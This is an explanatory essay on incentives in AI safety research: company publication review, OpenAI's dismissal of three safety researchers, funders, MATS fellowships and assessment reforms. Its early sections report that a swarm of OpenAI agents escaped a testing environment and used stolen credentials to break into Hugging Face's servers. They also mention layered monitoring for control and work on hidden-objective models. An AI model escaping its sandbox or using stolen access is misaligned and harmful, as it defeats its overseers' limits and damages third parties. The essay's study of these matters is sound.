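Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain neglected, and saw little reason for the four largest categories to shrink.

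The predictions about control and honesty look right, at least for OpenAI. In October 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it uses several layers of monitoring to catch misaligned models and unauthorised actions by AI agents, so that staff can step in before an incident grows. This is essentially control work. Delaney and colleagues had listed the study of models' written reasoning under honesty, because it can reveal whether an answer is sincere. Two of the three dismissed researchers, Korbak and Balesni, had worked on keeping that reasoning readable enough to monitor.

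Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take more interest in power-seeking if systems became capable enough to cause trouble. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Whether or not that behavior counts as power-seeking, OpenAI now had an obvious reason to study it.

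The same incident weakens one reason for expecting companies to neglect multi-agent safety, which experts later ranked near the top of their list of needs. Delaney and colleagues argued that nobody would know whom to blame when different developers' systems interacted badly. But all the agents in the swarm belonged to OpenAI. Companies that run large teams of their own agents will get the blame when those teams fail, so the argument applies only to interactions between different companies' systems.

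Model organisms were the least certain of the predicted gaps. Delaney and colleagues noted that Anthropic might keep working on them despite the incentives, and it did. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic described training a model with a hidden objective and challenging teams of researchers to discover it. Interpretability has been less secure than Delaney and colleagues expected, since Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its work in the area, as Transformer reported.

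These are single examples, mostly from one company. Checking the predictions properly would require a new count using the same eleven categories, and safety by design cannot be judged without one.

### Companies and universities compared

People often argue that companies study models in the laboratory and ignore the harm their products do in the world, while universities fill the gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the best data for checking this. It identifies 1,178 safety and reliability papers among the generative AI papers that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published from January 2020 to March 2025. It divides credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

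Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety, for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks. After they adjusted for authorship, 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) matched, compared with 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%). The table uses their counts to show each topic's share of the company papers and of the university papers. The rows add up to slightly more than the totals, probably because some papers match more than one topic.

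| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy (made-up facts, coding errors) | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
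| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

A gap of two percentage points is much smaller than the common argument implies. There is almost no difference on persuasion, auditing and copyright. Companies even devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability as a whole, 16% compared with 12%.

Despite the small overall gap, companies gave twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did. This fits the commercial explanation, since customers notice when a chatbot invents facts. Without papers on accuracy, the overall shares would be about 3% for companies and 5% for universities. Academics also wrote nearly all the influential work on bias.

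These figures are all rough because they rely on keyword matching. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones counted as safety research, so many of the rest may just have applied a language model to financial reports or hospital records. The true shares of research on harm in these settings are probably lower than 4% and 6%. No paper in the collection covered the risk that people become addicted to a chatbot or form a relationship with one.

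Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy, shared by some companies and academics, that prioritizes unlikely catastrophes, but their counts cannot separate these causes. The low figures for companies and universities may also have different explanations. Companies have records of how millions of people use their models, but publishing findings from them could bring lawsuits. Academics rarely get these records, though they have good reason to publish such findings. If lack of data is what limits academics, changing how universities count papers would do little for this kind of research unless academics also got the data.

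### Getting permission to publish

A company researcher who wants to publish usually needs approval. One former OpenAI employee described the process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, with little about its rigour. The employee said that review "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", because nobody wants to spend months on something the company may block.

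Company review could strongly affect which projects researchers choose even if reviewers reject few papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two projects each have a 60% chance of producing a paper. Reviewers approve 90% of papers like the first and 30% of papers like the second, which might embarrass the company. The chance of a published paper is then 54% for the first project and 18% for the second. A researcher who wants to publish will choose the first, so the second paper will never be written and there will be no suppressed manuscript to find later.

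A former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same person, also told Transformer that there was a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for discussion of its downsides. This testimony is anonymous and no review documents support it, but it resembles a better-sourced complaint about OpenAI's economic research. Four people told Wired in 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's negative effects on the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. One who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that his team risked becoming a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into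 AI Advocacy*.

OpenAI has also published unflattering economic findings. An article in Fortune (2026) highlighted several from a company report that August, including a chart showing that businesses' total use of its products barely grew in the last three months of 2025. The report also found no correlation between how much companies used AI and their revenue per employee. So review does not stop every awkward result, though weak sales are embarrassing in a different way from job losses or a dangerous model.

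Current and former Google DeepMind staff told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company had introduced stricter review, embargoed some papers for up to six months, and refused to release others, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Researchers said it held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that it also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so a wish to look good cannot fully explain its decisions. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a former researcher as saying the company now "cares more about product".

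Many of these restrictions concern trade secrets, and most of the papers involved were probably not about safety. A six-month embargo would still affect a safety researcher who hoped to return to a university. The embargo is longer than the gap between major machine learning conference deadlines, and another group could publish the same result first.

Companies also have a good reason to withhold research that would help attackers. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability is relatively harmless to publish, while some work on resisting attacks is safer kept private. This may partly explain why interpretability is so prominent in companies' published work.

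### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

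OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a statement quoted by ABC News, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It has not published details of any violation.

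Each researcher describes a different reason for being fired. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say that the executive had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it. They also say that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable. The letter says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and believed senior managers supported the work. Balesni thinks OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also deny leaking information to the press about a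 new model's design.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. An employer may have evidence it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect, and dismissed employees have an interest in a version that favours them. Both accounts could also be partly true, if the three broke a written rule that their colleagues had routinely ignored.

More broadly, the letter claims that the dismissals have made remaining staff afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives later asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. Neither the letter nor the request measures how many people changed their behaviour. The risk the researchers describe barely exists at a university, where sharing unpublished findings with an outside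 expert is normal and often earns credit. If company staff are unsure what they may share, the safest choice is to avoid projects that require outside help, including independent audits.

### Work that informs a release

Companies can use safety research without publishing a paper. By 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published policies on how they would test new models for dangerous abilities and respond to what they found. A researcher who runs one of these tests may be able to delay a release or add a safeguard within days, while a conference paper may never reach the people who make those decisions. Companies report some of the test results in system cards, documents published alongside new models.

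Incident reports can also appear faster than papers. METR released its detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in in late August, the month after OpenAI disclosed the incident. NeurIPS takes more than four months to decide whether to accept a paper. METR relied on people inside OpenAI who knew what had happened, but their contribution would not appear in a count of company papers.

A company that monitors its own agents gets daily evidence from a deployed system, which safety papers at the main conferences rarely draw on. The company's unpublished tests are probably more useful than any of those papers to someone deciding whether to release a particular model next month.

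However, work that is useful to a company may not be useful to everyone. Delaney and colleagues warn that a company has a reason to design evaluations that its models will pass. Hiring outside testers only partly solves this, because they may be lenient with a client that could hire someone else, as some financial auditors have been. Even a quick test does not inform a decision if nobody acts on the result. Strauss and colleagues complain that companies acknowledge in system cards that a model can be persuasive, but add no matching safeguard.

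A regulator also sees only what the company discloses. The doctoral student, now an employee, could finish her long study of safeguards and persuade her colleagues to fix every weakness she found, but a regulator who needed the study might never learn that it existed. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and Korbak and colleagues urge the company to keep that promise. Such access would let outsiders check the company's work without requiring the company to publish it.

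### What a count of company papers misses

A count of published papers gives only a minimum for the safety research a company does. Companies withhold some work, and other work never becomes a paper because nobody wants to spend time writing it up. The gap between what companies research and what they publish has probably grown since Delaney and colleagues collected their 80 papers. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, companies now withhold research that they might once have shared.

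The counts miss some public work too. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, but DeepMind had a team working on interactions between AI systems and had published a set of tests for cooperation among them. The search missed such papers when, for example, the title lacked the right keywords or the first author worked elsewhere. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where companies report some of their tests of persuasion. Their citation totals also omit an OpenAI paper on human feedback with about 13,000 citations, because their database held only an earlier version.

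Missing work is a bigger problem for comparisons between topics. The ten robustness papers in the 2024 study are a minimum, but the topic's true share could be higher or lower than the 13% reported. If companies had held back another 20 robustness papers and nothing else, robustness would have made up 30 of 100 papers. Human feedback's share would have fallen from 39% to 31%, making the two topics almost equal. Robustness is one of the subjects companies have most reason to keep private, so the study probably understates its share, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

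Selective publication can also distort what readers learn about a single topic. Suppose a company completes ten studies with reassuring results and ten with worrying ones, then publishes nine of the reassuring studies and four of the worrying ones. Even if all 13 papers were accurate, a regulator who read them would find about 69% reassuring, compared with 50% of the studies the company completed.

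## What do nonprofits, philanthropic funders and government institutes reward?

Safety researchers who leave academia are still assessed, but by different people. Nonprofits depend on a small number of funders, fellowship programmes choose and train many newcomers, and colleagues judge one another's work on internet forums. These assessors care less about conference papers than universities do, but they also find it easier to reward projects that show results early. Government institutes choose topics according to what officials need to know. The evidence comes from funders' records, one training programme's data and arguments among insiders, and none of it isolates the effect of a funding rule on what people study.

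### What a grantmaker can see

Suppose the doctoral student finishes her degree and asks a foundation to pay for her eighteen-month study of safeguards. The foundation must decide before there are any results, often with little to read. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's funders by Manifund, itself a funder, describes how several of them take applications. The GTR AI Safety Fund, a German programme, asks for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field, offers small grants through a form that takes about 15 minutes and decides in five days on average.

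Fast decisions help applicants with rent to pay, but a grantmaker who reads only three pages will probably rely on what fits in them, such as past papers, a well-known referee and a first result due within months. Work with these features is legible, meaning that an assessor can judge its quality quickly without deep expertise in it. The student would have little to show for most of the eighteen months, and her study would become legible only at the end, when she could say how well the safeguards held up.

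Competition for grants gives funders more reason to look for quick signs of quality. In one 2026 round, a programme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33, with grants averaging about $30,000.

Some funders pay for finished work, so they don't have to predict which projects will succeed. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on keeping AI systems open to correction by people, has paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work as well as making ordinary grants. But with prizes, the researcher has to fund the project first and gets nothing if it fails. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, this arrangement discourages risk.

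Funders also choose topics directly. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, called for people to found safety organisations and listed the initiatives it wanted. Funders consider researchers' conduct too. In October the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because it objected to a researcher's public statements.

The table gives examples of how long support lasts. The first row comes from *Apply by Jun. 7* (Dhan, 2026), a recruitment notice for the MATS fellowship, and the other figures are Manifund's.

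| Support | Size | Length |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing | 10 weeks |
| BlueDot seed grant | $20,000 to $200,000 | 6 to 12 months |
| AI Forge, a US government programme | About $1.5 million | 1 year |
| Multi-agent safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others | Up to $1 million | 1 to 2 years |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit | More than $70 million | 2 years |
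| Coefficient Giving's grant to BlueDot | $25.6 million | 3 years |

The two longest commitments to a single recipient went to established organisations. Six examples with public terms aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that the student might get her eighteen months by joining a nonprofit that already has the money. The nonprofit would then have to explain her work in its reports to funders, which would bring back some of the pressure to publish.

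A few funders come closer to the patient support that HHMI gives biomedical scientists. The GTR fund says it backs people rather than set projects, and its founder has committed €50 million over three to seven years. The fund only opened in September 2026, so it is too early to know whether its grantees explore more.

### Do funders discourage ambition?

In May 2026, AI safety researcher Dan Braun started an online discussion by praising colleagues who had pursued ambitious projects that hadn't worked out. He wished the median safety researcher were much more ambitious, and said that job and funding incentives discouraged ambition.

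Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs, many of which are at AI companies that steer people toward whatever problems are pressing at the moment. He didn't really agree about funding, and he doubted that more ambition would help. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tried its ambitious programme. But he thought interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because its researchers could have done more useful work instead, and that ambitious aims had made the research worse. He couldn't name an ambitious direction that he wanted the field to reward more.

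Braun's examples were some interpretability work, the theory of deep learning, agent foundations and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. Shlegeris pointed out that Byrnes had funding. Braun agreed, and said that all the directions he had listed had some, but argued that Byrnes could probably earn ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. This complaint is weaker than it first sounded, because it concerns how much income researchers give up to do the work, not whether they can do it at all. Braun also said he would expect the same bias in almost any research field, and that he didn't know whether grantmakers could fix it.

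Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, then said he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for technical research that met three conditions. The researchers were trying to reduce the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, they knew the safety community's literature well, and they were using mathematical methods to get stronger guarantees of safety. He offered the figure as a rough limit on how strongly funders could be discouraging such work. He didn't think it settled the dispute or that the amount was enough.

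Both men have a stake in the answer. Nadeau works for the funder, and Redwood is one of its larger grantees.

### What $40 million settles

Nadeau's figure of $40 million disproves the claim that nobody will pay for ambitious theoretical work. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2025. The $40 million is about 11% of that, though the two periods only partly overlap. Nadeau also noted that it was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent. That was true of 2025, when the fund gave $35 million, but its total for 2026 is $64 million.

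The case against Braun has grown stronger since May. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* described a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. This grant is four times Nadeau's total. Another $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

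These sums still leave out the proposals that funders rejected and the ones researchers never wrote because they expected rejection. A large total could also go to a few famous people, in which case a new graduate could infer little from it about her own chances. Testing Braun's claim would require all the applications a funder received. Judges who didn't know the outcomes could score each one for ambition and quality, and then check whether ambitious proposals were funded less often than equally good modest ones.

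Nadeau's conditions also cover only one kind of ambitious work. The student's study of safeguards is long and risky, but it wouldn't contain a theorem, so it wouldn't count toward the $40 million however well it went.

Other people in the discussion thought there was a shortage of people to judge proposals, not of money. One participant, who had seen a lot of grantmaking but had not been present for decisions of this kind, guessed with 80% confidence that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate many ambitious proposals. Those people are busy and have strong opinions and favourite research directions. Another participant thought that ambitious work faced a higher bar and that this seemed reasonable because such work is harder to do well.

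Whether a funder should back ambitious proposals can depend on how well it can judge them. Suppose, for illustration, that one ambitious proposal in 20 is worth 30 units and the rest are worth nothing, while every modest proposal is worth 2. A funder that can't tell which ambitious proposals are good would get 1.5 units from each on average, and should fund the modest ones. If an expert could narrow the field until one in five was good, each remaining ambitious proposal would be worth 6 on average, three times as much as a modest one. Insisting on early milestones is therefore sensible for a funder without such an expert but wasteful for a funder with one.

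Training more judges is difficult. MATS has tried to teach research taste, the ability to tell which problems are worth working on. One participant thought the attempt had failed because nobody had a good way to tell whether a trainee's taste had improved. Another said only that it had gone worse than one might hope.

Another, simpler objection to Braun's wish was that the median safety researcher is probably new to the field and may be new to research, and beginners learn faster from narrow projects that quickly show whether they have worked. This is a good reason for a newcomer to do the six-month attack first, but a weaker reason for the field to keep rewarding the same person for a fifth attack.

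### One large funder

Manifund's estimates for the main funders add up to about $566 million in 2025, with 72% coming from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). For 2026, the expected total is about $1.85 billion, with 54% from Coefficient Giving. These figures are rough because Manifund counts some money twice and its 2026 estimate for Coefficient Giving covers catastrophic risks in general, not just AI.

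There are also fewer independent sources of money than there are funders. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026. A researcher turned down by one may still find different evaluators at the other.

Much of this money is hard to apply for. The funders that Manifund lists as taking general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, under 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving runs open calls for particular purposes but usually finds grantees through its own research, and Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, doesn't answer most proposals. Researchers therefore have to get noticed first, for example by writing a widely read paper or post.

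Lewars (2026) argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that such a dominant funder makes its grantees cautious. One programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether an organisation survives. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars acknowledges that he would gain if donors spread their money around, because he advises wealthy donors and runs a small fund.

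His anecdote doesn't show how often the answer changed anyone's plans. Critics have complained elsewhere that the funder avoids people who might say something controversial, and that it doesn't state this preference clearly, so grantees have to guess. Some of those critics ran projects that it no longer funded. Some nonprofits are also less exposed to one funder's preferences. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters of one safety research organisation in 2025, including a university centre and a fund backed by AI companies, though Coefficient Giving is listed first.

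Having more funders would help an unusual project. If each funder independently had a 20% chance of seeing its merit, the chance that at least one would pay for it would rise from 20% with one funder to 67% with five. More funders would also help harmful projects. If each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly backing one, the chance that at least one of five would do so is 41%. Lewars calls this the most worrying objection to his view, and replies that a handful of professional funders who compare notes can keep the danger small. Comparing notes would also make their judgements less independent, so the unusual project would lose some of its advantage.

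A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This could help unusual proposals, which have to persuade only two people, but it also makes those two people's blind spots matter more.

### Assessors who know each other

Funders, nonprofits and AI companies draw on an overlapping circle of people, many of them in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer gives the example of METR, the nonprofit that examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired former employees of the funders Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's primary funder, as the article discloses, though the article is fairly critical of this circle.

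Knowing an applicant saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that he had to vet strangers from scratch, whereas with someone he knew "it's just so much easier". An acquaintance may also be a safer choice, because he has seen how they work. A capable stranger needs another way to get his attention, and papers can help. Counting research output therefore helps people who have no friends in the field, because it doesn't depend on personal connections.

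Shared opinions could also narrow the range of topics. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has blamed the enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". If he is right, philanthropic funders have been adding to the most crowded topic at the main conferences rather than supporting neglected ones. This is one critic's explanation, and the subject's popularity with students would account for much of the same growth. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled their conflicts of interest in good faith, and similar conflicts arise in academia, where people also hire, fund and marry one another.

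### Fellowships

MATS places newcomers with experienced mentors and is one of the field's main training routes. In the recruitment notice for its ten-week autumn 2026 term, MATS says that participants have co-authored more than 200 papers with over 12,300 citations, and that 80% of pre-2025 graduates work directly in AI safety or security. The programme therefore advertises itself partly by output counts, the measure a university department would use, and partly by where its alumni work.

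MATS starts to shape which topics its trainees work on when it chooses mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 trainees, but MATS expected to accept 80. It chose mentors based on experts' ratings of different research directions and tried to consult people with a range of views. This is much closer to judging the content of research than counting papers is. It also means that a direction the experts rate poorly will get few newcomers, regardless of what the newcomers would have preferred.

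Ten weeks is too short even for most quick papers. Many trainees apply for a four-month extension, which brings the total to a little over six months, about the time the student would have needed for her attack on a chatbot. In its account of the 2024 extension, MATS describes legible, high-quality output as one of the aims. The deadlines for NeurIPS and an interpretability workshop both fell in May of that year. MATS writes that such deadlines "shape [trainees'] approach and focus" and recommends that more trainees plan their projects around them.

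About 75% of the trainees on that extension published a paper, a forum post or a piece of software. Conferences accepted work from 57%, but the account is inconsistent about whether this means 57% of the whole group or of those who had published. These figures come from surveys with only 16 and 18 respondents out of 36 trainees.

*Do application features predict post-program publications?* has figures for more years. It is an unsigned analysis that appears to use MATS's records but isn't on the programme's website, so some caution is warranted. The table compares people who did only the main term with those who stayed for an extension.

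| Programme | Published after the main term only | Published after an extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Over the four programmes, 59% of the first group and 75% of the second had published. Extra time may have helped, but the people who stayed were probably more likely to publish anyway, because in 2024 MATS required a mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a good research plan for the extension. The median person in each group had three publications or fewer, which fits a programme that encourages people to finish a paper and isn't much evidence of salami-slicing.

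Fellowships may matter more as a filter. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made roughly 120 offers. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short, then scored the rest against set criteria. On the largest track, research skills made up half of the score, and the programme reduced that half by up to 40% for people whose experience was far from the mentors' subjects. This is understandable because the programme has to satisfy its mentors, but it makes the field harder for outsiders to enter, and the field is sometimes accused of ignoring them.

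A companion analysis, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), found that a standard coding test, which is easy to score, was almost useless for predicting later performance. In three programmes, an admitted applicant had a better score than one who wasn't admitted about 70% to 78% of the time, but among those admitted, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of their work. Some of this weakness is a statistical effect, because people chosen partly for high scores don't differ much in their scores. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight but keeping a score for publication record, which predicted who would publish later. Scoring publication record is a reasonable way to find people who will publish, but it gives little indication of whose work will change a decision.

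Some fellowship alumni publish their work outside conferences. When MATS surveyed 72 alumni of its earlier programmes in 2024, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers. Most said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme. One said that a workshop paper and the skills learned in the programme led directly to a job in alignment. These data don't show what trainees would have studied if they'd had two years instead of six months.

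### Publishing on forums

David Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia tend to give him three reasons for not publishing at conferences: everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy and nobody wants to do it. These are one professor's impressions rather than a survey. None of the three reasons is that reviewers would reject the work, and the people assessing these researchers weren't asking for papers.

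The first reason is also the weakest from a regulator's point of view, since the regulator doesn't work with them.

A stronger reason is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, now head of the Alignment Research Center, summarized the view of someone who expects AI to match human abilities within two years: "We can't be standing around writing." A preprint avoids the wait for reviewers, so the argument against conferences is about the work of turning a result into a paper.

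In the replies to Krueger, one researcher estimated that the work of getting results into a machine learning conference would cut some people's research and discussion by half or more. He thought a clear blog post would reach as many readers with far less effort, and he had got to know neuroscientists by emailing them about their papers. Another replied that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so individuals who weigh the effort only against their own benefit will publish too little. He also thought that reviewers would quickly reject some forum posts for duplicating work the writers had never heard of. Both could be right about different people, since a well-known researcher can get a stranger to read an email, while a newcomer may need a paper for that.

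Forums reward authors with votes, often within hours of posting. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective and admits authors who have won "significant trust" from existing members, chiefly by posting good work on LessWrong; a professional job in alignment isn't enough. Forum readers can recognise an important idea that would baffle a conference reviewer, but they may also be quicker to accept one that fits what they already believe. One MATS alumnus hoped to avoid writing things up only for them to collect some votes and slip "into oblivion", which suggests that a popular post can have as little effect as an uncited paper.

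Researchers who want faster publication and outside criticism have options such as preprints and a new alignment journal. Unlike company staff, they rarely need a communications department's permission to use them.

### Government institutes

A government institute can choose research that informs a decision an official has to make. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science department, tests advanced models and advises ministers on the risks. When the government gave the institute its current name in February 2025, it said the work would focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

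That choice fills one of the largest gaps at the academic conferences, where dangerous-capability evaluations hardly appear, but it leaves out most of the harms that Silva and Oduro say safety research neglects. Ministers made the choice openly, and voters or a new government can change it, whereas a topic at a university can disappear gradually because papers on it don't get accepted.

The institute also supports more basic research through its Alignment Project, which is a pooled fund of more than £27 million, according to Manifund. The backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several of the philanthropic funders described above. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was giving $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. Manifund doesn't list amounts for the other backers, so it is hard to tell how much of the money comes from companies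 whose models the institute tests. Although a government body awards the grants, some of the money, and perhaps some of the advice on which research is promising, comes from the same philanthropic circle.

In the United States, the AI Forge programme brings together two research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and the government's centre for AI standards. It pays universities to work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Interpretability has little need of the extra support, but control is so rare at the main conferences that a few awards of $1.5 million could noticeably change research on it. An academic who wins an award still has to produce results within a year, and will probably want to publish them at conferences too.

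Meeting officials' needs can be demanding, because those needs follow the political timetable. The student's study of safeguards would suit an institute while ministers were deciding whether to make safeguards compulsory. If they decided after six months, the institute would find it hard to justify paying her for the other twelve.

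## What happens when assessment rules are changed?

When assessors change a rule, researchers and journals adapt to the new one, sometimes in ways that defeat its purpose. If output counting steers AI safety research toward certain topics, weakening it should change the mix of topics. Reforms have so far been a poor test of this idea because most are recent or voluntary, and some of the strictest applied to everybody at once, leaving no comparison group. The evidence is mostly before-and-after counts and organisers' accounts, plus a case study of one country, and very little of it concerns research topics.

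### Changing what counts

In 2012 a group of journal editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). It recommends that institutions not judge individual papers or researchers by journal-based measures such as the impact factor. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) grew out of a European agreement published in July 2022. Its members promise to rely mainly on expert judgement, supported by numbers, and to credit contributions such as software and data.

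Organisations choose whether to sign DORA, and those that do probably already cared about the problem, so comparing them with non-signatories would not isolate the effect of signing. Journal impact factors, DORA's main target, also matter less in machine learning than in other fields. A department could ignore impact factors and still count NeurIPS papers, which would follow the wording of DORA's request but not its intent.

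In February 2020, China's education and science ministries ordered universities to stop paying cash bonuses for papers and to stop basing hiring and promotion directly on counts of indexed papers. The ministries wanted assessors to read a few representative works instead, at least a third of them from Chinese journals. China's annual output of papers kept growing afterwards, but this doesn't show that the reform failed, because research spending was also growing and departments could go on counting papers informally.

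Since 2014, the UK's REF has rewarded universities for research that changed something outside academia, such as a law or a medical treatment. Universities describe these changes in impact case studies, which made up 20% of the overall result in 2014 and 25% in 2021. The plans for the next exercise, due in 2029, keep engagement and impact at 25% and drop the rule that every eligible researcher must contribute at least one output. A department could then support someone through an eighteen-month study that produced no paper. But a department needs only a handful of case studies and often writes them years after the research, so they won't help much with a junior researcher's next job application.

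Lithuania has changed its assessment rules several times, so it offers a longer record. Dagienė (2025), in *Quantitative research assessment and its unintended consequences*, traced the changes through regulations, publication data and 57 interviews. Until 2004 the government kept a list of approved national journals, which critics said rewarded quantity. In 2005 it replaced this with a list of approved databases, hoping to push researchers toward international journals. Lithuanian journals responded by switching to English and applying to join the databases, so researchers could publish in domestic journals that counted as international. Domestic journals came to dominate the country's output in the Web of Science, and the government dropped the second list too.

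Expert panels later gained the power to reject articles from journals they suspected of inflating their citations. They suspended 156 journals between 2012 and 2019. Universities earned no points for articles in those journals, even if the articles were sound, because the panels did not assess individual papers.

Lithuania's output in indexed journals rose considerably, so the rules achieved part of their aim, but each new list also gave somebody a reason to find an easy way to qualify for it. If hiring committees in AI safety began counting policy reports, new report series with friendly editors would probably appear within a year or two.

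### When a paper costs little to produce

The reforms above mostly respond to problems that existed before chatbots. AI has since given assessors another reason to stop counting papers. A count is useful only if good researchers can produce papers more easily than weak ones, and AI reduces that advantage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the applicants for a job are careful researchers and half are careless. If 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones can produce three papers, a committee that shortlists people with three papers gets a list that is 80% careful. If AI tools raise those figures to 95% and 90%, the shortlist is only 51% careful, barely better than choosing at random. Requiring ten papers could make the shortlist even worse, since people who don't check their work will reach ten first.

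Some of the best 2026 evidence comes from inside AI safety. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) examined submissions to a workshop whose programme they chaired. Submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Single-author papers rose from 9% to 24% of submissions and accounted for over a quarter of the growth since 2024. The share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%. Both kinds of paper contained more AI-written text than average, according to the detection program Pangram. The chairs, all specialists in the subject, often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed.

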